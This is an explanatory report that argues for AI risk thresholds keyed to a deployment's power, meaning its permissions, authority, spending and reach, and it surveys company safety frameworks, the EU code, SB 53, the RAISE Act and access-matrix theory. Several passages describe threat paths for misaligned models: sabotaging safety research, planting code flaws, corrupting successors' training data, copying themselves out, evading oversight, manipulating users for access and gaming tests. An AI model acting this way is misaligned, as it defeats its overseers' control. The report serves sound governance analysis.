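# Setting AI risk thresholds by a system's power rather than its capability

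## What a risk threshold is, and how power differs from capability

In risk management, a threshold is a stated condition that, once met, obliges someone to act by adding safeguards, seeking approval, telling a regulator or stopping. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power have relied on thresholds for decades, but thresholds for artificial intelligence are newer. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to set out the points at which severe risks from an AI model or system would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies were increasingly defining such thresholds in terms of capability. Capability is what a model can do when it has the means, and developers usually estimate it with tests.

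A threshold could instead depend on power, which covers the effects a deployed system can bring about, the money and computing it can commit, how many people its actions reach, and how hard those actions are to undo. Two copies of the same model have the same capability but can differ enormously in power. Whether a power threshold could replace or usefully supplement capability thresholds depends on whether anyone can measure and enforce it separately.

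Every threshold has three parts: a quantity to measure, a level of that quantity, and a duty that applies once the level is crossed. One threshold in the European Union's AI Act, for example, measures training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the Act classes a general-purpose model as one that may pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The level and the duty can change while the quantity stays the same. An American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used training compute, but it set the level ten times higher and attached a lighter duty, mostly to notify the government and report test results. The argument for a power threshold is mainly about which quantity to measure.

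### Compute, capability and estimated risk

Koessler and colleagues distinguish thresholds by what they measure. Compute thresholds, like the one in the AI Act, have an advantage because developers can forecast a model's training compute before training begins. But compute matters only because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and capability matters only because it can lead to harm. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as an initial filter to pick out models that need a closer look, not to decide whether a model is safe to release. Most experts seem to agree. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) put 98 statements to 166 specialists from government, business, academia and civil society. The specialists were divided over what compute thresholds are for, but widely agreed that compute alone should not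 determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable.

A capability threshold is one step closer to harm. A developer might decide, for example, that nobody may release a model without extra safeguards once it can give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. Capability is a proxy for risk because many skills have both good and bad uses. A model that helps chemists develop medicines may also help someone develop a toxin. The proxy is imperfect, since the risk also depends on how many malicious people can access the model, how competent and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues add that a company can set thresholds that are too strict if it considers only what a model could do and not how likely the harm is, because other factors may prevent the harm.

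The remaining kind measures risk itself, as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A comparable rule for AI might be that the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues use the name "risk threshold" only for this kind. Many people use it for all the kinds, so "estimated-risk threshold" is clearer.

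An estimated-risk threshold directly measures what people care about, but the estimates are unreliable. Nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate how likely an AI system is to contribute to a rare disaster, and a company that wants to release a product has a reason to produce a low figure. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend a compromise in which companies first state how much risk is acceptable, then trace the paths by which a model could cause harm, and use those paths to find the capabilities at which the risk would become too high. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

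A model's risk therefore depends on much more than its capability, and many of the other factors concern the setting in which it runs. The Seoul commitments already allowed for thresholds on "deployment contexts". The experts in the Schuett and colleagues survey generally agreed that different thresholds should use different metrics, including deployment context and a system's level of autonomy. They also generally agreed that some thresholds should not depend on the model at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published one such proposal, in which a trait of the developer, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development, would trigger regulation. A power threshold would instead depend on where the model is deployed.

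### Three deployments of one model

A deployment is a model together with the tools, credentials, limits, users and supervision it has in one setting. The following examples are three invented deployments of a single model.

- **Deployment A** is a chat assistant with no tools and five million users. It produces text, and anything further that happens is up to the people who read it.
- **Deployment B** is a coding agent that can write to one repository, a shared store of source code. An automatic pipeline releases whatever the repository contains, using production credentials, which are the keys to the live service.
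- **Deployment C** is an operations agent. It holds administrator credentials and can spend up to $50,000 a day.

All three get the same score on a capability benchmark because the model is the same, so any threshold on that score applies to all of them or to none.

The equal score is a deliberate simplification that makes the other differences between A, B and C visible. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, points out that the material around a model can change what it is able to do. A model with no skill in cyberattacks might acquire some if its standing instructions include the manual for attack software. The paper therefore proposes auditing AI systems, meaning the model plus its prompts and reference databases, instead of bare models. Real versions of A, B and C would probably differ a little in capability.

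### From capability to power

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations (2025)* gives a philosophical definition of capability, under which a machine-learning system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Because this definition is conditional, a system can have a capability whether or not it will ever have the occasion, tools or access to use it.

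The word for those surroundings is affordance. The psychologist James Gibson used it in 1979 for what things offer to whoever might act on them, such as the edibility of an apple or the walkability of a trail. In AI auditing, Sharkey and colleagues define a system's available affordances as the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has. An internet connection is an affordance, and so is a tool for running code. They then sort capabilities by how much the surroundings have to supply:

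- *Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do under any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage, with no computer running it, still has the absolute capability to chat.
- *Contextual capabilities* are what it could do right now, with the affordances it has. A system that knows how to browse the web but has no connection lacks the contextual capability to browse.
- *Reachable capabilities* add whatever it could do with affordances that it could obtain from where it stands. A model that cannot add two six-digit numbers, but can browse, could find an online calculator and add them that way.

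Giving a system more affordances leaves its absolute capabilities unchanged but enlarges the other two kinds of capability. Conversely, a model that trains offline on a fixed body of text may gain a great deal of absolute capability while the only thing it can do in its context is predict the next piece of text. The usual division between training and deployment is therefore only a rough guide to danger, and Sharkey and colleagues warn against giving a system in training unconstrained internet access or full control of a supercomputing cluster.

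They treat absolute capability and affordances as independent, and hold that auditing should increase with either. One of their main recommendations is to audit any decision to expand a system's affordances. This is nearly a power threshold, with a quantity to track (affordances) and a duty (the audit), but it sets no level because every increase would count. They also define affordances very broadly, including the "extent of system distribution", meaning how many people a system interacts with and how deeply it is built into other systems. A's five million users would therefore count as an affordance, though it is useful to track distribution separately, as reach.

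A system may have an affordance but not be allowed to use it in certain ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes affordances from permissions, the authorisations under which a system may use them. For example, an email account is an affordance, and authorisation to send messages without a person's approval is a permission. In what follows, a permission is an action that a system may directly take on some resource. B has permission to write to its repository but not to act on the live service.

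Yet B can change the live service at any time, because the pipeline releases anything B writes. A system's authority is this larger set of all the effects it can bring about, directly or through programs and people that act on its output. Someone who inspected B's permissions would find a single modest entry and could easily conclude that the deployment was harmless. B would have far less authority with the same permission if an engineer had to approve each release.

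Power includes authority, as well as the resources a system can commit, its reach, and how irreversible its actions might be. C can spend up to $350,000 in a week, which matters even if each purchase is ordinary. With administrator credentials, C might also delete records, which would be more serious if no one had kept a copy.

Researchers define these terms differently. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities (2025)*, which presents a framework for governing AI agents, uses "capabilities" for the actions a system can carry out autonomously with its tools and resources. C is far more capable than A under that definition. This report follows benchmark designers in calling the two equally capable and C more powerful. In computer security, an "object capability" is an unforgeable token that grants access to something.

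### Ability and ableness

Political philosophers met the same difficulty in defining a person's power. Peter Morriss, in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), separated ability, which is what one can do in general, from ableness, which is what one can do in one's current circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) draws a closely related distinction. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court and without a racquet, the same player has only the general ability. Running a capability test is like bringing the player to a court and handing over a racquet. It shows how well the player can serve under those conditions, but not whether the player will have a court and racquet later.

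The same article describes another distinction, from the philosopher Kadri Vihvelin, that fits A, B and C even better. An agent's narrow abilities depend only on its internal make-up, so exact duplicates share all of them, while its wide abilities also depend on its surroundings. Copies of one model are close to exact duplicates, but they can have very different wide abilities in different surroundings.

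Philosophers disagree about whether general or specific abilities are more basic. On one view, a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. On another, a general ability is a set of specific abilities across some range of circumstances. If the second view is right, no test can measure capability independently of circumstances, because the tester always supplies some. A poor score may then reflect poor tools. Capability and affordance would still differ, but a capability score would mean little without a description of the tools the system had during the test.

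The political scientist Keith Dowding has persistently criticized Morriss's distinction. In *Ableness and ability*, Dowding (1990) argued that it breaks down under analysis, and tested it on the pivotal voter, the committee member whose vote decides the result. The political theorist Brian Barry had said that such a voter has power as ableness. Dowding replied that the voter has neither ability nor ableness, because who is pivotal depends on the chance ordering of everyone's preferences. In his view, each member has a resource, a vote, that can be used powerfully under the right conditions.

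The objection also applies to B. Its write access is a resource too, and gives it control over a live service only while the pipeline runs unattended. If someone else in the company adds a review step, B's power falls although B hasn't changed. B's power is still real, but any measure of it holds only under a stated set of conditions. Dowding did not want to give up the idea. The 1990 paper accepts that a similar distinction, made on normative grounds, is important for understanding power and liberty, and *Power, Capability and Ableness* (Dowding 2008) calls Morriss's version important for measurement.

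The later article also discusses what Morriss called the vehicle fallacy, the mistake of equating power with the resources that convey it. Dowding argues that this is not a mistake if one measures the resources relative to what others hold. For example, C's $50,000 a day could overwhelm a small supplier but would go unnoticed in a currency market, so a threshold that only counted dollars would treat very different amounts of power alike.

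### The case for a power threshold, and two doubts

The simplest argument for a power threshold is that A, B and C fall on the same side of any capability threshold, although an error by C could shut down a company's systems and an error by A would produce a bad paragraph. An evaluation result means different things depending on where the system will work. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* notes that a system's skill at classification has a different significance in healthcare or criminal justice than in recommending films.

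Power also seems easier to know and to change than capability. People set permissions and spending limits, usually in writing, whereas they have to discover a model's capabilities by experiment. An operator can revoke a credential in minutes, but removing a skill from a trained model is much harder. Stix and colleagues rely on a version of this argument in their work on loss of control, their term for events in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. They concentrate on deployment context, affordances and permissions, which a policymaker can act on today, because researchers understand so little about how capabilities and tendencies contribute to such events. They also observe that a system with harmless aims can still malfunction. A limit on power would contain the damage from a software fault as well as from a system pursuing something its operators did not want.

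Power may not vary independently of capability in practice. Sharkey and colleagues call the two orthogonal, and logically they are, since someone can give a weak model administrator credentials or cut a strong one off from outside systems. But Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to push more advanced systems into higher-stakes work with broader access. Capable systems might also widen their own access, for instance by manipulating poorly informed users into granting it. Sharkey and colleagues also note that highly capable models are more likely targets for theft, and more likely to be able to copy themselves out of their developer's control. If power tends to follow capability, a threshold that is triggered only once a system has power may be triggered too late, and a capability test would have given an earlier warning.

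The other doubt is that some harms need only advice. Suppose the model behind A, B and C can explain how to make a biological weapon. A has no tools and no money to spend, so a measure based on permissions would rate it close to zero, yet a reader with a laboratory could follow its instructions and cause the harm. Authority, as defined above, includes effects through people who act on a system's output, so in principle it covers this case. But the amount of authority depends on how good the instructions are, and finding that out requires a capability test.

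## What safety frameworks and AI laws already count besides capability

Most leading AI developers publish a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangers the company watches for in its most advanced models and the precautions it will take as they appear. The thresholds in these frameworks mostly concern capability, but the frameworks, and now several laws, also refer to what a system has access to, how much people rely on it and how widely a company uses it.

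The role of access in each document matters for a power threshold. In a few clauses, access or use helps trigger a duty. More often, a developer merely considers access when assessing a model's risk, or restricts access as a safeguard after a capability test or a compute figure has already triggered the duty.

### Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come closest to a power threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, contains a table of four situations that call for stronger precautions. The first column has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", although the surrounding text calls all four capability thresholds. Two rows concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that automates research. The other row has the title "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes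 settings", and it applies to systems that meet all of these conditions:

- People rely on the system heavily.
- It has extensive access to sensitive assets.
- It has a moderate capacity for pursuing goals on its own and for subterfuge.
- As a result, it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

The first two conditions concern deployment, the third concerns capability, and the last concerns a consequence. The same model could therefore cross the threshold in one organisation but not in another. Anthropic expects the row to apply first to systems that major AI companies use extensively, because those systems could interfere with their successors' training and with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. It might later apply to systems inside governments.

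The row is much narrower than a general power threshold. It would probably apply to none of the three invented deployments. The chat assistant, A, has no access to sensitive assets. The coding agent, B, and the operations agent, C, could each do serious damage to one company, but that would not normally make a global catastrophe more likely. Even with the same model, C might cross the row's threshold if its administrator credentials controlled the computers an AI company uses to train new models.

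Anthropic gives no number for any of the four conditions. It does not state how many decisions must depend on a system, which assets count as sensitive, or how much access is extensive. The row on automated research is far more specific. A developer crosses that threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably relate to automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

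These numbers are still open to interpretation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers could take that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is a lower bar, so version 3.1 ruled that reading out. Version 3.4 clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down by as much. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Over the same months, it did not change the conditions in the high-stakes row, perhaps because their general wording gave readers less to object to.

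### From a capability trigger to an access trigger

The high-stakes row replaced a requirement that a capability threshold used to trigger. Under earlier versions of the policy, once a model crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. To avoid this problem, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

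Two weeks later, version 3.0 introduced the current row under the name "High-stakes sabotage opportunities". This supports one argument for a power threshold, that a company can more easily determine where it uses a model than exactly what the model can do. The support is limited because the new row still requires a judgement about subterfuge, one of the hardest capabilities to test.

Anthropic has since changed the label. The corresponding chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) was called "Sabotage" in the February edition, while the August edition and version 3.4 of the policy use "misalignment". The row's old title referred to the opportunities a deployment offers, whereas the new one puts the system's character first and the setting second.

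Crossing this threshold has modest consequences. Anthropic commits to describing its systems' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It also recommends that any frontier developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, because AI systems may get better at detecting and manipulating tests.

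The strictest promises in the policy depend on the research threshold instead. Anthropic calls a model that crosses it "highly capable". If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also get an outside review if a risk report on a highly capable model omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. A system that crossed only the threshold in the high-stakes row would trigger neither duty.

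The research threshold also depends on more than a model's capability. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes a filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the assessment concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading. This is a precedent for a threshold that a company can cross before any one of its models does, although duties that depend on a "highly capable" model are then harder to apply.

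### Which models Anthropic examines, and with what evidence

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and chooses which models to include partly by how they are used. Each report covers every publicly available model. It also covers an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. An internal model used for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is included automatically. If Anthropic had two identical internal models and used only one for such research, only that one would be guaranteed a place in the report. The policy does not define "large-scale".

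Version 3.0 compared a new internal model's risks with those of Anthropic's public models. Version 3.4 compares them with the risks of models in earlier reports, so a model about as risky as its predecessor may not need to appear in a new report unless it does autonomous research at scale. Version 3.4 also lets a report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. A month's delay probably matters little for capability, which stays fairly stable after training, but it matters more for access, because an administrator can grant new credentials in minutes.

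The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one known only as Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's staff used both "heavily" for coding and agentic work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Because Model 2 was both unusually capable and heavily used, it is hard to tell from this case how Anthropic would treat a weaker model with equally broad access.

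The chapter describes eight paths by which a model with "powerful affordances" inside an organisation could lead to catastrophe. For example, the model might deliberately do poor work on safety research, hide flaws in code for a later model to exploit, corrupt its successors' training data, or copy itself to outside computers. Two of the paths involve other AI developers and major governments. Most paths require particular kinds of access, such as the ability to change training data.

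Anthropic then breaks the risk from these paths into parts, which one can write as

*R* = *p*₁*h*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂*u*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃*u*₃

The three terms stand for misalignment that Anthropic already knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up across a broad range of inputs, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. In each term, *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the catastrophic harm to expect if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Access has no separate symbol, but it affects both *h* and *u*. If new credentials doubled the harm a model could do, *h* and the whole term would double, even if the model were no more likely to misbehave. If the credentials also gave the model access to a system that nobody monitors, *u* would rise.

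Mowshowitz objects that this formula is only an accounting identity. It is true by definition, and it helps only if someone can measure the factors. Anthropic does not put a figure on each factor, but argues for eight claims, which include:

- The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to secretly undermine the company's oversight.
- Known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm.
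- Severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have escaped notice.
- Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most of the rest.

The evidence comes from tests of whether models can hide their reasoning, experience with earlier models, alignment assessments, and safeguards such as monitoring, code review and sandboxes (closed environments for running software). Anthropic argues separately that the safeguards would work against reversible threats and against irreversible ones. None of the eight claims is about how much access the models have. A model's access and use are part of why the report covers it, but the argument that it is safe depends mainly on its capability, its tendencies and the monitoring around it. Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if the claim about covert capabilities were false.

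Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic would notice a model misbehaving, since the company ran tests in which models had unintended internet access and discovered this only in a later review. The August report also discloses a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Both cases weaken the argument that power is easier to know than capability because people set permissions in writing. The access a company intends a system to have may differ from the access it actually has. Axios reported that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", partly because of such incidents.

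Mowshowitz also doubts that companies will stick to their thresholds. If a model technically crosses one but seems harmless, he expects the developer to rewrite the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He would like companies to honour thresholds even then, because an advance commitment is worth little otherwise. A threshold without numbers is easier to ignore, because the company can conclude that a system's access is not yet "extensive" without publicly rewriting anything.

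### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets capability thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model reaches the "High" level when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" when it could open up new ones. Severe harm means, roughly, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it needs them during development too. OpenAI listed the ability to act autonomously over long periods only as a subject for research, without a threshold.

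Deployment matters more in deciding when OpenAI must assess a model. The framework covers new frontier models, and also existing ones if OpenAI significantly changes how it deploys them and the earlier assessment no longer fits. Examples of such changes are releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and letting customers fine-tune it. The framework also covers important agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. Whether OpenAI must add safeguards after an assessment still depends mainly on the capability levels.

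OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules. In November, it described a three-stage process in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model needs one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This kind of trigger doesn't require a numerical threshold. Anyone at the company can tell whether staff have begun to use a model, but they might never agree on whether its access is extensive. The stages are coarse, though. Letting a hundred employees chat with a model and letting it edit the code that trains its successor would both count as staff use, even though the second gives the model far more authority.

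Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also starts from capability. Its third version, published in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further precautions. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. When a model reaches one, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before releasing the model to the public. For the more advanced levels concerning AI research, Google DeepMind extended this review to large-scale internal deployments.

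In that last case, the need for a review depends on use as well as capability. A model that could greatly speed up AI research needs a review if the company deploys it widely internally, but a small trial of the same model might not. Again, no number defines "large-scale". Google DeepMind also describes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. This involves assessing whether a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight, which resembles the third condition in Anthropic's high-stakes row. Google DeepMind did not add a matching condition about access to sensitive assets.

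### The European code of practice

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes company safety frameworks as a foundation for the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. But legislators have mostly chosen triggers other than capability, because a law must first settle which companies it covers, and nobody can run capability tests on every developer's models to find out.

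In the European Union, training compute makes that first selection, at the level of 10²⁵ operations. Providers above it can then follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security includes the fullest official list of things that matter besides capability. Under the heading of model affordances and other sources of systemic risk, providers must consider, among other things:

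- access to tools, to computing power and to physical systems, including critical infrastructure
- how easily a model can scale up, for instance by running many copies in parallel
- how the provider releases and distributes it
- how much human oversight it has
- how many businesses and individuals use it
- how it interacts with other AI systems

This list covers much of what a power threshold would measure, but it also includes facts that are not means of acting, such as how vulnerable a model is to theft. The list also has no levels. A provider must consider tool access when it analyses a risk, but no particular amount of tool access obliges it to do anything more.

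Another part of the code requires providers to define measurable tiers of risk, which they use to decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and may also include its tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable metrics. A provider could therefore include permissions or spending limits in a tier, but could not define a tier by them alone.

The code does mention affordances as a possible trigger for the lighter evaluations that providers carry out between full assessments. Providers choose the "trigger points" for these evaluations themselves, and the code suggests defining them by time, training compute, stage of development, user access or affordances, among other things. A provider could, for example, run a quick set of tests whenever it connects a model to a new kind of tool. Providers must also update their report on a model if changes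 in its affordances or use undermine the earlier reasoning. These clauses come close to Sharkey and colleagues' recommendation that auditors examine any expansion of a system's affordances, but they usually require providers to evaluate the model again rather than limit its access.

### Two American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers whose yearly revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing and following a safety framework. The revenue test resembles the Carnegie Endowment's proposal to regulate based on traits of the developer, but it measures a company's resources rather than the resources any AI system can commit.

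Once a developer is large enough, the law also covers how it uses its models. Its framework must explain how it handles catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. Extensive internal use is therefore a legal trigger, but like the usage triggers in company frameworks, it has no numerical threshold.

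SB 53 defines harm much more exactly. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind involves a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and another involves a model that evades the control of its developer or user. The law's definition of harm therefore depends partly on how a system is supervised, but removing supervision does not by itself give a developer new duties.

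New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law. The bill originally counted how much a developer had spent on computing, but the amended law uses training compute and the same $500 million revenue figure as California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

Both laws place these duties on the companies that develop models. If a logistics firm rents a model, gives it administrator credentials and lets it spend $50,000 a day, as in deployment C, neither law requires the firm to assess or report this, because it did not train the model. The model's developer may be subject to the law but may not know which credentials its customer has given the model.

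### Triggers, evidence and safeguards compared

The table sets out the main triggers and what happens when someone crosses them.

| Framework or law | Trigger | Quantity measured | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, high-stakes row | A heavily used system with sensitive access could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely | Reliance, access, capability and consequence; no number | Report on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk |
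| Anthropic, research row | Models could replace all research staff, or automation doubles the pace of progress | Capability and cost, or rate of progress; numbers for cost and pace | Stronger security and monitoring; outside review or delay in some circumstances |
| Anthropic, scope of risk reports | An internal model does large-scale, fully autonomous research | Use; no number | Include the model in the next report |
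| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model reaches the High or Critical level | Capability | Safeguards before deployment, or during development as well |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Deployment conditions change significantly | Change in deployment; no number | Assess the model again |
| OpenAI, November 2026 process | A model moves to staff use or to release | Stage; no number needed | Review before the move |
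| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a critical capability level | Capability; for advanced AI research, also the scale of internal use, with no number | Review a safety case |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Compute | Assess and mitigate systemic risk |
| EU code of practice | Trigger points that the provider chooses | Time, compute, user access, affordances or others; no set number | Run a lighter evaluation |
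| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue | Compute and company size | Publish and follow a framework; report on risks and incidents |
| SB 53 | A large developer decides to use a model extensively inside the company | Use; no number | Review assessments and safeguards |
| RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue | Compute and company size | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours |

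Many of the safeguards also restrict people's access to a model. For the chemical and biological rows, Anthropic uses access controls to decide who may use a model without the usual filters. Its security plans limit which employees can reach the model's weights and give them only the permissions they need. These measures do not directly limit the model's power, which refers to what the model can do to the systems around it.

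The recommendations for the high-stakes row include limits on the model, such as dividing up internal systems so that it cannot reach all of them, restricting what it may do, and having people or software review its code. OpenAI's framework similarly states that the design of the surrounding system can prevent a misaligned model from taking harmful actions. In Anthropic's case, access helps determine whether a system meets the threshold, and limiting access is one of the recommended safeguards. A company could therefore bring a system back below the threshold by revoking enough of its credentials.

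However, these documents give numbers only for compute, revenue, research costs, the pace of progress, deaths and property damage, not for a system's access, so nobody can say how many credentials would be enough. Two companies could give the same model the same credentials and reach opposite conclusions about whether it had crossed the threshold, and an outside auditor would have no agreed measurement to show that either was wrong.

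## Permissions and authority: what access-control theory can bound

Computer scientists have had an exact notation for access since the early 1970s. It came from work on shared computers, where designers had to stop one person's program from reading or damaging another person's files. Two auditors can use it to describe a deployment in the same way and work out what the system could come to affect, although it does not define how much access counts as "extensive".

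### The access matrix

Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, described a table called an access matrix. It has a row for each subject, meaning a person or program that can act, and a column for each object, meaning anything that needs protection. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. Deployment B, the coding agent whose changes go live through an automatic pipeline, might have this matrix:

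| Subject | Repository | Pipeline settings | Live service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | read, write | none | none |
| Release pipeline | read | read | write |
| Engineer | read, write | own, read, write | read |

The agent's permissions are the entries in its row, so it can read and write one repository. Most cells in a large organisation's matrix would be empty, and real systems don't store the whole table. Some store each row with its subject, as a list of object capabilities, and others store each column with its object, as an access control list of every subject with rights to it. An auditor with only access control lists would have to check every object's list in the organisation to find out what B may do.

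The matrix also changes over time. Under Lampson's rules, the owner of an object can give anyone any right over it, and other subjects can pass on a right they hold if it is marked with a copy flag. The engineer in the table could later let the agent edit the pipeline's settings.

Whoever draws up the matrix has to decide what counts as a separate object, which Lampson considered a matter of convention. This choice can leave a lot of access out of the matrix. Many software teams keep a pipeline's settings in a file inside the repository. If B's company does this, the agent can already edit the settings, and the "none" in its row is wrong.

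### Whether a subject can ever obtain a right

Because rights can move, an auditor needs to know what a subject could have later as well as what it has now. Computer scientists call this the safety question. Given a matrix and the rules for changing it, can a particular right ever appear in a cell that lacked it? *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this question for every system.

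In their model, the rules take the form of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are in the matrix and, if so, carries out a fixed list of steps, such as entering a right, deleting one, or creating a new subject. These steps are enough to imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following a table of instructions. The imitation works like this:

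- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, which also marks the cell that the machine is reading.
- Each instruction becomes a command that deletes and enters rights just as the machine would erase and write symbols. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

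The right that stands for the machine's final state can then appear in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can answer every safety question. There is even a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix.

This result is less discouraging than it sounds. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, complain that people often misread it as proof that nobody can ever answer the safety question. Harrison and colleagues themselves said that it did not rule out answers for particular systems, and they found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs only one step. In such a system, the shortest sequence of commands that leads to a leak has at most

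*g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1

commands, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, *s* the number of subjects and *o* the number of objects, with subjects included among the objects. The matrix for B has three kinds of right, three subjects and six objects, so an auditor would have to consider sequences of at most 3 × 4 × 7 + 1 = 85 commands. However, real systems seldom meet the condition. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two steps.

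Another approach is to fix a simple set of rules in advance. In the take-grant model, a subject with a "take" right over another subject or object can copy any right that the other holds. A subject with a "grant" right over another can give the other any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects and give up rights. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives an algorithm that answers a version of the safety question for this model in time proportional to the size of the system.

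Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* explains why the question becomes so much easier. One can draw the system as a diagram with an arrow for each right. If a take or grant arrow joins two subjects, they can cooperate to pass rights in either direction, whichever way the arrow points. A group of subjects joined in this way, which Bishop calls an island, therefore shares every right that any member has. Rights can also cross between islands along certain chains of arrows, called bridges. Creating new subjects never connects islands that had no bridge between them, so the algorithm can ignore future subjects and only has to look for a suitable path to someone who already has the right.

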